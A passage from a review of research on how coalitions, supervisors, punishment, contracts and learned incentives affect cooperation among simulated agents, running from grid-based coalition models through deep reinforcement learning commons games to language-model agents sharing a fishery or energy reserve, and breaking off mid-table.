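If an agent surrounded by eight coalition members stays independent, all eight defect against it, and it can earn at most 8 even without the penalty for facing a large coalition. If it joins, it earns 24 before tax, so joining is better at any tax rate below two-thirds. With the penalty, an agent that stays outside a coalition of 100 earns about −29, so joining is better at any tax rate.

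A group member would earn 40 instead of 24 by defecting against its eight fellow members, but the rules don't allow it, so the dilemma disappears as soon as an agent joins a group. A paid supervisor's tax has to cover monitoring and punishment, but on Burguillo-Rial's grid members obey automatically and the leader spends nothing on enforcement. The 99% figure shows that agents will join a group whose members all have to cooperate, which is a much weaker result than agents learning to cooperate.

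The outcome also contrasts with the theory of stable coalitions, in which outsiders usually earn more than members and coalitions stay small. The results differ because members on the grid, unlike herders on a shared pasture, can limit their cooperation to each other, as in the exclusive clubs that Aşan and Sanver studied.

### The same rules on other networks

Because few real groups are arranged like a grid, Salazar and colleagues ran Burguillo-Rial's rules on two other kinds of network, with 1,000 agents and 50 runs for each. In a small-world network, each agent has about ten neighbours, many of whom are neighbours of each other, and a few long links connect distant parts of the network. In a scale-free network, most agents have few links and a few hubs have very many.

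| Network | Coalitions | Independent agents | Leader's tax | Members' payoff after tax, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (earlier results) | 1 | – | under 1% | about 99% |
| Small-world | about 60 | about 5% | about 44% | about 20% |
| Scale-free | 1 | about 18% | about 44% | about 50% |

The small-world coalitions did worse than no institution. With the payoffs Salazar and colleagues used, agents who all defect earn 1 per game out of a possible 3, or 33% of the maximum. Members of the small-world coalitions kept only 20% of the maximum, even though about 95% of the population belonged to a coalition, so membership was a misleading measure of success.

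The two networks failed for different reasons. On the network with 60 coalitions, members who kept 20% after the 44% tax had earned about 36% before it, barely more than under general defection, so defection between coalitions destroyed most of the possible gain. On the scale-free network, members earned about 89% before tax, so they were cooperating well and most of their loss went to the leader. If all members earn about the same, a leader who takes 44% from each of about 820 members collects roughly 640 times what one of them keeps.

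Salazar and colleagues traced the small-world problem to the rule for agents with average payoffs. Members often left their coalition by chance, but they went straight back because they were still committed to neighbours inside it, many of whom were linked to each other. The small coalitions therefore never dissolved. Without this rule, a single coalition formed, the tax dropped to about 5% and members kept about 90% of the maximum.

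Competition kept the tax low in small-world networks, where agents have similar numbers of neighbours and any of them can become a leader. Leaders undercut each other, much as rival candidates do in Hooper and colleagues' theory. On a scale-free network, a hub may have around 150 neighbours, while most agents have around 20. Hubs gain followers quickly and face few rivals. Similarly, Axelrod had found that when every actor on the ring could reach every other, one powerful actor tended to dominate.

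The same repair did harm on the scale-free network, where agents who left the coalition now took longer to return and about a third of the population was independent at any time.

### Limits on what leaders can charge

Salazar and colleagues then changed the rules for leaving a coalition by removing commitment and letting leaders disband coalitions that gave them low payoffs. Agents came together about 12.5% faster on small-world networks and about 50% faster on scale-free ones. In Axelrod's model, an actor that neither gave nor received commitments did very poorly, but coalitions in the new model could work without them, perhaps because members no longer decided whether to help each other in a fight.

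Random departures were harder to replace because, although they made coalitions unstable, they also let agents leave small coalitions for larger ones. Salazar and colleagues instead let members leave over high taxes. Each agent has two numbers, the highest tax it will accept and the probability that it will rebel if its leader charges more. From time to time, it sends both numbers and its payoff to other agents. An agent that receives several such messages adopts the numbers of the sender with the highest payoff. Agents also change their numbers at random, but rarely.

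The leader sets the tax without a vote, but starts to lose members if it charges more than they will accept. This design combines all three remedies, because a leader governs a coalition whose members use social learning to limit what the leader can take. Agents copy an attitude to the leader instead of a move in the game, so imitation doesn't spread defection as it does in a well-mixed population.

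On small-world networks, agents first formed about 80 coalitions, which merged under one leader after about 1,100 steps. By step 2,000, about 99.5% of agents belonged to the merged coalition. They paid about 2.5% in tax and kept about 93% of the maximum. The agents had settled on a 55% chance of rebelling against an excessive tax, and this threat was strong enough that few needed to leave. On scale-free networks, a stable coalition formed within 200 steps, but the tax stayed at about 20%. Agents needed few extra messages, about 40 each on the small-world networks and four each on the scale-free ones.

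Salazar and colleagues call the result fair and say that members no longer suffer extortion. It is an improvement, but a leader who takes 20% from each of nearly 1,000 members collects about 250 times what one member keeps. Even with a 2.5% tax, the leader collects about 25 times what a member keeps. In Hooper and colleagues' model, competition would leave a leader no better off than a member, and the leaders in Salazar and colleagues' model don't even have to monitor anyone.

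Salazar and colleagues also removed the leader after 4,000 steps, which made every member independent at once. Small coalitions appeared and soon dissolved. A single coalition re-formed in under 100 steps on scale-free networks and under 600 on small-world ones. This was two to four times faster than the first time, because agents had already learned what tax to accept and when to rebel.

That is good evidence that the group can replace a missing leader, but it doesn't cover a leader who stays and governs badly. The simulated leaders can overcharge or disband the coalition, but they can't let favoured members defect or order everyone to exhaust a resource.

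### Coalitions of reinforcement learners

Weerakoon's *Coalition Formation for Simulating and Analyzing Iterative Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) puts reinforcement learners into a similar model, motivated mainly by the tragedy of the commons. The grid has 2,500 agents, which play at random for the first five rounds to gain some experience to learn from. After that they can form coalitions.

Some agents use Q-learning, and others use a simpler rule that averages past rewards and gives them more weight when many neighbours cooperated. The Q-learners here store one value for each action, regardless of the situation, so they resemble the memoryless learners that usually end up defecting. However, they also store their last ten encounters with each neighbour.

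Members must still cooperate with each other. Learning affects how they treat outsiders and which neighbour they consider best, and so which coalition they join. They pay a single joining fee instead of a tax every round. The fee is a fixed amount minus the logarithm of the coalition's size, so it is lower for larger coalitions. A leader whose members are doing badly dissolves the coalition, and a leader may merge its coalition with a neighbouring one that is much larger and richer.

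Total payoff fell at first, which Weerakoon attributes to independent defectors, and rose as more agents joined coalitions. Q-learners did better than agents using the simpler rule. Weerakoon then varied how far away agents could find opponents, with these results for Q-learners:

| Neighbourhood radius | Independent cooperators | Independent defectors | Coalition members | Coalitions | Members of the largest |
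|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 104 | 1,554 | 818 | 24 | 71 |
| 1 | 5 | 49 | 2,398 | 48 | 139 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 5 | 2,446 | 45 | 171 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 4 | 2,446 | 45 | 364 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2,459 | 41 | 377 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2,466 | 34 | 228 |

With a radius of 1, each agent has eight neighbours. Independent defectors nearly disappear at this radius and vanish at radius 2. But the population remains split into dozens of coalitions, and leaders defect against everyone outside their own coalition. Coalitions at radius 1 average about 51 agents, including leaders. If a coalition were a square block of 49 agents, about a fifth of its members' games would be with outsiders. A substantial share of games can therefore end in defection even when nearly everyone belongs to a coalition.

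Weerakoon concludes that the method helps solve the tragedy of the commons "to some extent". But the simulation has no stock of fish or grass that agents could use up, so it can't show whether their behaviour would preserve one.

### When the penalty changes the game

Burguillo-Rial's penalty for facing a large coalition applies to any agent who meets a defector, whether that agent cooperates or defects, so it lowers both the S and P payoffs. Weerakoon objected to penalising cooperators and applied the penalty only to mutual defection, which lowers P and leaves S unchanged.

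With the standard payoffs, an independent agent who meets a defecting member of a coalition gets the following:

| Size of the coalition | Burguillo-Rial: defect | Burguillo-Rial: cooperate | Weerakoon: defect | Weerakoon: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | −3.6 | −4.6 | −3.6 | 0.0 |

Under Burguillo-Rial's rule, defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Under Weerakoon's rule, an agent facing a coalition of three or more does better against a defector by cooperating than by defecting. Its payoffs are then ordered T > R > S > P, which makes the game Chicken.

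A coalition member faces no penalty for defecting against an independent agent, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the other side's coalition size, and an independent agent counts as a coalition of one. The member therefore still does better by defecting, whatever the outsider does. In the only equilibrium, the member defects and receives 5, while the outsider cooperates and receives 0. This is close to Axelrod's tribute, because the weaker side gives in to avoid a more damaging fight. When two coalitions of at least three agents meet, they play Chicken, in which each side does best if it defects and the other gives in.

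Other payoff values would only move the threshold, because P falls below S once a coalition has more than e^(P − S) members. This happens at three members if P exceeds S by 1, at eight if the gap is 2, and at 55 if it is 4. Weerakoon requires T > R > P > S in the unadjusted game. That order holds against the coalition of 139 at radius 1 only if P exceeds S by more than 4.9. With a smaller gap, agents facing the largest coalitions were not in a prisoner's dilemma.

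The decline in independent defectors therefore has at least two possible explanations besides learning: coalition members had to cooperate, and defecting against a large coalition no longer gave an advantage. Weerakoon compared learning rules only with coalitions available, so the comparison can't separate these effects. A comparison without coalitions would be especially useful because, as Mangold and colleagues note, learners with fixed positions on a grid can come to cooperate in other ways, for example when they know their neighbours' payoffs.

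The two penalties may also explain why Burguillo-Rial's agents ended up in one coalition while Weerakoon's stayed in dozens. Weerakoon attributes the single coalition to the penalty on cooperators. If a large coalition hurts outsiders even when they cooperate, they can escape the damage only by joining it. They have less reason to join if cooperating prevents the damage.

### Letting members choose

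A fairer test would let members defect against each other. Peleteiro, Burguillo and Bazzan (2012), in *How Coalitions Enhance Cooperation in the IPD over Complex Networks*, combined learning with coalition formation and had members decide how to behave.

The same three researchers had earlier studied learners with social attachments in the spatial iterated prisoner's dilemma. They started from the view that individual learning leads players to the Nash equilibrium, so it does not select cooperation. Learners given social relationships, such as a place in a hierarchy or membership of a coalition, ended up cooperating, especially when coalitions emerged. This favours coalitions over hierarchy as the researchers modelled them, but it does not settle which would work better on a commons, because a hierarchy can mean anything from a ranking to a supervisor who fines defectors.

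Peleteiro, Burguillo and colleagues (2013), in *Fostering cooperation through dynamic coalition formation and partner switching*, objected that leaders in the earlier coalition models make every decision and keep what members pay them, and that the networks never change. They also called the assumption that coalition members cooperate "too restrictive". In their own model, coalition members decide collectively, without a leader, how to treat each other and how to treat outsiders, and agents can replace partners who have treated them badly.

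Agents who could both form coalitions and switch partners earned up to 15% more than agents who could do only one, and up to 30% more than agents who could do neither. This comparison is more informative than Weerakoon's because it shows what each option adds. When agents switched partners more often, they formed fewer, larger coalitions.

The agents in this study cooperate by trading resources they own, and they gain from doing so. They share no common stock. More than 80% of agents became traders when resources were not scarce. The benefit of switching partners grew with the supply of resources, reaching 20% when they were plentiful. If the same pattern held on a commons, partner switching would help least when the stock was running low.

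### A society of supervisors

In *Evolution of Cooperative Hunting in Artificial Multi-layered Societies*, Bao and Banzhaf (2020) designed a fuller hierarchy, inspired by animals such as elephants and spotted hyenas. Agents belong to layers, and each supervisor is responsible for a cluster of agents in the layer below and may have a supervisor of its own.

Subordinates learn by Q-learning and report their actions and payoffs upwards. A supervisor combines the reports into one recommended action, giving more weight to subordinates who have cooperated with it before. It then compares results with a randomly chosen supervisor of the same rank, and is more likely to copy that supervisor's recommendation if the other group earned more. Finally, it passes the recommendation down to its subordinates, who use it to adjust how fast they learn and how much they experiment.

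Supervisors in this design guide agents but do not fine them. Bao and Banzhaf's agents play a modified Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each can settle for a hare. If both hunt the stag, neither gains by switching to hares, so advice that helps them coordinate may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection would remain dominant despite the guidance.

That holds only if the hunters get a large enough share of the stag, and rank determines their share. An agent in the top layer gets half of the original payoff for hunting stag, an agent in the next layer gets a quarter, and the share halves with each further layer down. Agents who hunt hares don't share their catch by rank, but thieves take part of it.

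Suppose a shared stag hunt is originally worth 4 to each hunter, and a failed attempt to hunt stag alone is worth 1. A hare is worth 3 if the other agent hunts stag and 1.5 if both hunt hares, and thieves take half of it. The payoffs are then as follows:

| Layer | Both hunt stag | Hare while the other hunts stag | Both hunt hares | Stag while the other hunts hares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
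| Second | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Agents in the top layer still face a Stag Hunt. In the same hunt, agents in the second layer face a prisoner's dilemma, because hunting hares gives them a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. In the third layer, two agents who cooperate get lower payoffs than two who defect, so they have no reason to want everyone to cooperate.

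Heavier theft would make cooperation attractive again. An agent in the second layer would prefer to join a stag hunter if thieves took more than two-thirds of each hare, and an agent in the third layer would prefer to if thieves took more than five-sixths. With lighter theft, supervisors might still urge everyone to hunt stag, but their advice would benefit them and harm their subordinates.

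## Deep reinforcement learning agents in simulated commons

In most of the simulations so far, cooperating takes a single move. Deep reinforcement learning lets researchers study agents that must also learn how to harvest sparingly or keep rivals away. Each agent has a neural network that receives an image of its surroundings and chooses among simple actions, such as stepping forward or turning left. Nobody tells the agent which sequences of actions amount to cooperation.

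### Cooperation as a learned policy

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* gives a test for whether such a world contains a dilemma. Researchers choose a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two cut-offs. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperative, those above the higher one as defecting, and those in between as neither. The researchers then have pairs of policies play whole episodes against each other and use the average earnings as R, S, T and P. The world is a sequential social dilemma if these values satisfy the usual inequalities, which require greed, fear or both as a motive for defecting.

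The paper applies this test to two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple reappears a fixed time after an agent picks it. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting a rival gives no direct reward, but the shooter can collect apples alone while the rival is gone. Agents trained for 40 million steps fired more often when apples were slow to reappear and when hits removed a rival for longer. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a catch earns a larger reward if both are close by, so cooperation means hunting together.

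Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so they would look the same in a payoff matrix. But agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that a larger network helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game, which was aiming at a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack.

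In both of these games, agents with a higher discount factor defected more. This was unexpected because, in the theory of repeated play, cooperation is easier to sustain among players who value the future more. An attack in Gathering takes time now and brings extra apples later, so it is worth more to a patient agent.

Gathering has scarcity but no tragedy of the commons, because apples reappear at the same rate however greedily the agents pick them.

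### How learners exhaust a commons

Perolat and colleagues built a world that agents can ruin. Twelve agents pick apples, and the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

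If an agent picks every apple in a patch, the patch does not grow back for the rest of the episode, which lasts about 1,000 steps. Agents can "tag" each other with a beam, which removes the target for 25 steps. Tagging carries no reward or fine, but it takes time that the tagger could have spent picking apples.

Each agent used deep Q-learning to maximize only its own reward. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably and almost optimally, so deep Q-learning can produce restraint when an agent has no competitors. Groups of twelve agents went through three phases.

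For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were poor at finding apples, and the stock stayed healthy. Tagging brought them no benefit, and they soon stopped doing it. The group's total harvest in this period was close to its peak.

The agents then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode, which left every agent worse off. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. Measuring only their skill at finding apples would not have revealed this collapse.

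The total harvest began to recover at around episode 1,500, when agents learned that tagging a rival left more of the scarce apples for themselves. They gradually began tagging when apples were plentiful too. The harvest rose to slightly above its original level because tagged agents were out of the game and couldn't pick apples. Keeping an average of three of the twelve agents out would take about 120 tags per episode. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

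This is a remedy of a sort, but it works by reducing the number of harvesters, and those that remain need not show restraint. It also leads to too much fighting. Late in training, an agent always earned more with a policy that used tagging than with one that didn't, so all twelve tagged in equilibrium, although the group would have earned the most with only five taggers.

### Exclusion by force

In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues created a simple hierarchy by giving only one of the twelve agents the ability to tag. That agent drove the others out of a small territory and harvested it sustainably. The others depleted most of the rest of the map and earned less.

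An agent that controls a territory bears the full loss from overharvesting it, so it has a reason to limit its harvest. But unlike the paid supervisor in Hooper and colleagues' theory, it has no reason to protect anything outside that territory.

Perolat and colleagues then let every agent tag and added walls that divided the map into regions. Earnings were more unequal when each region had a single entrance, because one agent could guard it. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance took far more than the others. Its lead eventually faded when the regions were equally productive, but lasted when one region was richer. With more entrances or no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage.

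Force can therefore preserve part of a commons, but mainly for whoever controls it.

### Agents that dislike inequality

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* leaves the agents' powers alone and changes their rewards. Its agents lose reward when their recent earnings differ from those of others. For agent i in a group of N, the adjusted reward is

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

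Here rᵢ is the ordinary reward, eᵢ and eⱼ are running totals of earnings in which older rewards fade, and the sums cover all other agents. The weight α applies to being behind, which the researchers compare to envy, and β applies to being ahead, which they compare to guilt. The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Groups of five agents played two games. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, as in Perolat and colleagues' environment. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. Agents in both games can fine each other, which lowers the punisher's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Ordinary learners did badly in both games.

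Aversion to being ahead worked best in Cleanup. Two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river, and the group's total earnings rose without the waste of heavy fines. An agent that is ahead can reduce the gap by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others. But most of the group had to have this aversion, since agents without it could exploit those with it.

Aversion to being behind worked best in Harvest, where one agent with it was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. Suppose this agent and three others each have a running total of 6, and a fifth agent has 14. Being 8 behind the leader reduces the averse agent's adjusted reward by 5/4 × 8 = 10. If it fines the leader, it is no longer behind the leader, but it loses 1 and falls 1 behind each of the other three, which reduces its adjusted reward by 1 + 5/4 × 3 = 4.75 instead of 10. The fine therefore raises its adjusted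 reward immediately, even if the apples never recover. With ordinary rewards, the agent would have to learn that a fine now leads to more apples much later.

When the researchers delayed the inequality penalty, its benefits disappeared. This supports their explanation that the penalty works as an early warning, linking an agent's action to harm that would otherwise appear much later.

However, the fines used up a large part of the group's gains in Harvest, so the number of apples eaten rose much more than the agents' total earnings. The researchers had also given the agents a concern about inequality, so they were no longer purely self-interested.

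### Paying for punishment

A punisher gives up very little when it loses 1 to fine the target 50. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* tests a punishment that takes 10 from the punisher and only 3 from the target. Five deep Q-learners play the iterated prisoner's dilemma and decide after each round whether to punish, but anyone who punishes a defector also receives a bonus.

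With a bonus of 7, an agent that punished a defector lost 3 overall, and no population learned to cooperate, even when punishing defectors improved an agent's reputation and agents could choose partners by reputation. With a bonus of 12, the punisher gained 2 overall, and all the populations learned to cooperate. The researchers ran every version 20 times.

As in the theory of a paid supervisor, agents punish when doing so increases their own reward. But a supervisor's tax comes out of what the group produces, while this bonus comes from outside the group. With the bonus included, punishing a defector changes the group's total reward by −10 − 3 + 12 = −1. If the members had to fund the bonus themselves, each punishment would reduce their total reward by 13.

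The experiment also compared direct punishment, in which agents punish their own partner, with punishment by a third party. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation, and combining the two led to the most, but direct punishment alone produced the highest total reward. Agents using direct punishment often punished cooperators at first, but almost entirely stopped after learning that they were rewarded only for punishing defectors. Populations with third-party punishment kept punishing some cooperators, which reduces the group's reward by 13 each time and earns no bonus.

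*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that cooperation can be unstable when rewarding or punishing others lowers an agent's own payoff. In earlier methods, agents learned both how to behave and whom to reward or punish, and cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. It collapsed because of second-order free-riding, in which agents stopped sanctioning others once the sanctions were working.

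The analysis used a game much like the one Sigmund and colleagues used. Ten agents can contribute, defect, stay out, or contribute and also punish defectors, losing 0.35 in reward for each one they punish. The agents learn from their own rewards instead of copying others. If the other nine each defect 20% of the time, an agent can expect 1.8 defectors, so punishing leaves it 0.63 worse off than only contributing. Learning therefore moves agents away from punishing, and cooperation failed from every starting point.

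Cooperation could last if punishers also fined contributors who didn't punish, but only when enough agents started out as punishers. One of three example runs reached lasting cooperation. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, copying and rare experiments could lead even a population of defectors to stable enforcement, so agents that learn alone may not take the same path as agents that copy.

Dong and colleagues' solution adds a limited kind of social learning, which encourages agents who behave alike in the game to punish alike. In the ten-agent example, contributors and punishers adopt whichever of their two strategies is more common, with a probability of 20%. This made cooperation stable from a wider range of starting points than fining those who didn't punish did. A version for simulated worlds also produced stable cooperation in a commons and in a game where agents provide a public good.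 The rule avoids the usual danger of copying success, because contributors never copy defectors. But it can weaken enforcement, because punishers will stop punishing if most contributors don't punish.

### Submitting to an authority

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, tested Thomas Hobbes's argument that people can escape a war of all against all only by submitting to an absolute ruler. Its four agents used Q-learning tables instead of neural networks. They moved around a 4 × 4 grid, claimed the squares they crossed and earned a reward of 1 per turn for each square they held. An agent that invaded another's square gained 10, and the victim lost 25.

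Long then added three mechanisms:

- **Shared learning:** when one agent learns from a move, the others update their own tables as if they had made it.
- **A binding vote:** after each round of turns, the agents vote on whether to defer to a "Sovereign". If more than half agree, nobody can invade until the next vote.
- **Rewards and penalties:** everyone receives a bonus when the vote passes. If it fails, those who voted to defer lose 10.

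In three runs, agents with these mechanisms quickly learned to defer, and invasions fell to zero. Ordinary Q-learners voted to defer only occasionally and kept invading each other.

The result is little evidence of whether an authority can solve a dilemma, because Long's Sovereign is a rule of the game. It makes no decisions and collects no tax, and no agent can disobey it. Its bonus (15 in the main experiment) may also be large enough to explain the result. An agent with a quarter of the grid earns 4 + 15 = 19 per round by deferring, compared with about 15 for a successful invasion that nobody retaliates against. The ordinary Q-learners could receive the same bonus, but Long's program didn't let them learn from it.

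Long did not test the three mechanisms separately, so the experiment can't show whether the vote mattered. Cooperating may also have been easier than in a prisoner's dilemma. Long calculated the game's payoffs in 15 trials, and about two-thirds of the results were Stag Hunts, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Long suggested making the Sovereign a learning agent to study how badly it could govern before cooperation failed.

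### Hierarchies that agents invent

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, didn't give any agent more power than the others. In each episode, six agents formed random pairs and played Chicken, choosing either "hawk" or "dove". Each agent could see only whom it was facing. The payoffs, with the row player's first, were:

| | Dove | Hawk |
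|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Hawk** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

A dominance relationship exists when one agent regularly plays hawk against another that plays dove. All 300 populations settled into a full set of these relationships. They produced 248 distinct hierarchies, only 17 of which contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A. Since all the agents started with the same abilities, rank depended on chance events early in training. Dominance also depended on agents recognising each other. The more often Rachum and colleagues gave agents a false identity for their opponent, the weaker the dominance relationships became.

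The hierarchies could also outlast most of their members. Rachum and colleagues put two trained agents into a new group with four untrained ones. In the median case, 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched those in the trained agents' old group, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The newcomers learned by trial and error rather than by copying others. They played against agents that responded to a subordinate's challenge by playing hawk, which gave both sides a payoff of −10.

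Rachum and colleagues measured who yields to whom but not group welfare. The game's payoffs show that rank raises the total payoff by preventing fights. A pair with a settled ranking earns 5 − 2 = 3 together, while two doves earn 0 and two hawks lose 20. If agents could not recognise each other, then in the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each would play hawk about 38% of the time and a pair would lose about 1.5 on average.

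The gains are unequal. In a hierarchy without cycles, the top agent averages 5 per game and the bottom agent averages −2, so the bottom agent would be better off if everyone played dove.

The benefit to the group also depends on the payoffs. In the version of Chicken in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a hawk and a dove earn 4 and 1, while two doves earn 3 each. A settled ranking would give a pair 5 in total, instead of the 6 they would earn from mutual restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a hierarchy would not last without further threats, because a subordinate facing a defector does better by defecting too. The study shows that learners can use rank to decide who gives way, but on an overused pasture someone must also limit what the dominant herders take.

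### Binding contracts

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) added binding contracts to simulated worlds. In a harvesting game, for example, a contract could make an agent pay the others whenever it picked an apple from a sparse patch. They proved that if agents can observe the full state of the world and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total reward.

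This result is stronger than Tewolde and colleagues' theorem, which shows only that a good equilibrium exists. Learners may still not reach a good equilibrium, because an agent has to discover which contracts are worth proposing, and it can't tell what a contract is worth until the group has learned how to behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore developed a training method to help agents explore contracts. The payments are also automatic, so agents can't cheat, and the designer chooses which contracts they can propose.

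### Learning the incentives themselves

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) automated part of the designer's work. They wanted agents to sustain a shared resource even after a shock, such as a sudden loss of apples.

They first recorded 500 episodes in which two agents moved at random around an 8 × 8 grid with 16 apples, and they removed some of the apples halfway through each episode. They gave each episode a resilience score based on how much the agents ate, how many apples remained, how equally the agents ate, and how long they went without food. The score compares these measures with their values without the removal, and a poor result on any one measure lowers the whole score.

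A program then searched for a reward function that would give higher total rewards to more resilient episodes. The best function used six features the researchers chose, including how close each agent was to an apple and how many apples surrounded it. During training, each agent received this shared reward as well as its ordinary reward for eating. When agents were trained on the shared reward alone, some versions made them so cautious that they preserved apples but ate few.

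In tests, the agents faced three shocks: a loss of apples, a period of slow regrowth, and a spell in which one agent moved at random. The agents ate the last apple in only 13.2% of 500 episodes, and ate more in total than agents trained by the other methods. One agent tended to roam while the other stayed near the edge of the grid. Their resilience scores were significantly higher than those of agents trained only to eat, but not significantly higher than those of agents trained with QMIX, a standard method for teaching agents to work as a team.

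They then tried a 16 × 16 grid with four agents and three trees, each of which disappeared for good once agents had picked it bare. The results over 50 episodes were:

| Training | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple | Average length (maximum 2,000 steps) | Average apples eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned incentives and eating | 6 | 1,923 | 22.9 |
| Eating only | 25 | 1,450 | 16.7 |
| None (random movement) | 50 | 760 | 14.5 |

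The survival rate was 88% with the learned incentives and 50% with the ordinary reward. The average resilience score rose only from 0.81 to 0.89, which was not statistically significant, so the evidence for better survival is stronger than the evidence for greater resilience as the researchers define it.

This method reduces the need to write a reward by hand, but people still decide what counts as a good outcome and which features the reward can use. Agents cannot reject the new incentives. The program also needs a complete view of the world to score an episode. In a real fishery, it would rarely have that view or hundreds of recorded collapses to learn from.

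### How much depends on the design

Training choices can change the results as much as the institution does. In Gathering and Wolfpack, agents defected less when they learned from a larger store of past experience. In preliminary tests by Rachum and colleagues, higher learning rates made hierarchies unstable, and agents that had settled into a rank later changed it. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared 27 versions of their method before choosing one, partly because some that scored well on resilience gathered little food.

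The main experiments in this section also used small groups of two to twelve agents, and a method that works with four may fail with hundreds. Dong and colleagues note that earlier methods for learning to reward and punish worked only with two or three agents.

Most of these studies also start with the institution already in place. The researchers supply the fines, the bonus for punishing, the binding vote or the enforceable contract, and the agents learn how to act under it. Perolat and colleagues come closer to showing an institution emerge, because their agents learned to guard territory without being told to, but the researchers still had to provide the beam the agents guarded it with. They point out that their agents couldn't bargain, build consensus or appeal to a local official, as people who share a resource often do.

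## Language-model agents as equals: shared resources, sanctions and contracts

A reinforcement learner starts out knowing nothing about apples or rivals, and may need millions of steps to discover that stripping an orchard leaves it with nothing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which probably includes many accounts of the tragedy of the commons. Researchers describe the situation in words, and the model replies with a decision, often after reasoning in writing. Its network usually stays the same throughout the experiment, so it adapts only because each new prompt lists what happened in earlier rounds.

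Language-model agents make institutions easier to compare because, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, a language model can read the rules of any mechanism, whereas designers have to build a reinforcement learner for a particular one. The agents' cooperation is harder to explain, however, because an agent may have calculated that cooperating is in its interest, or it may be repeating a familiar answer or following a hint in the prompt.

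### Talking about the catch

In GovSim's fishery, five copies of a model share a lake that can supply each of them with 10 tons of fish a month indefinitely. They choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk freely before the next month. Piatti and colleagues also built two scenarios with the same mathematics, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river. The researchers worded the instructions to encourage neither greed nor cooperation.

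In the main comparison, from 2024, eight of the 13 models never kept a resource going for the full twelve months. GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53.3%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo at 40%, Qwen-110B at 20% and GPT-4 at 6.7%. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, five in each scenario. GPT-4o succeeded eight times and GPT-4-turbo six times, which is too small a difference to rank them. GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

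Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor foresight. When they asked each model on its own how much to harvest, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable harvest also made the resource last longer.

Talking helped to make up for this. When the four models with survival rates above 10% couldn't communicate, overuse rose by 22%. When they could, the agents in most conversations agreed on limits at or below the sustainable harvest. More than half of what they wrote was negotiation, nearly all the rest was information, and about 1% was excuses or punishment. The agreements weren't binding, and such agreements can't solve a prisoner's dilemma that players face only once, but GovSim's agents met every month and could see who had broken an agreement.

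Adding one sentence, which warned agents that the stock would shrink "if everyone takes more than" a stated amount, also lengthened survival by an average of four months. Piatti and colleagues present this as a test of universalization, the moral principle of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. However, the stated amount was the sustainable harvest, which the agents found difficult to calculate, so the improvement may owe as much to being given that amount as to moral reasoning.

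### Newer models and a shrinking reserve

Newer models can still exhaust a commons, at least when they can't talk to each other. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. In each run, four copies of one model managed electricity for users who had a surplus by day and a shortage at night. After using its own surplus, each agent still needed 2.75 kWh, so the four together needed 11 kWh from a shared reserve each night.

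The reserve held up to 60 kWh and regrew like a fish stock, fastest when it was half full. The researchers varied only the speed of regrowth. The table shows how far the reserve fell below the half-full level on average, from 0 (it never did) to 1 (it was always empty), over ten runs for each entry:

| Fastest possible regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
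| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
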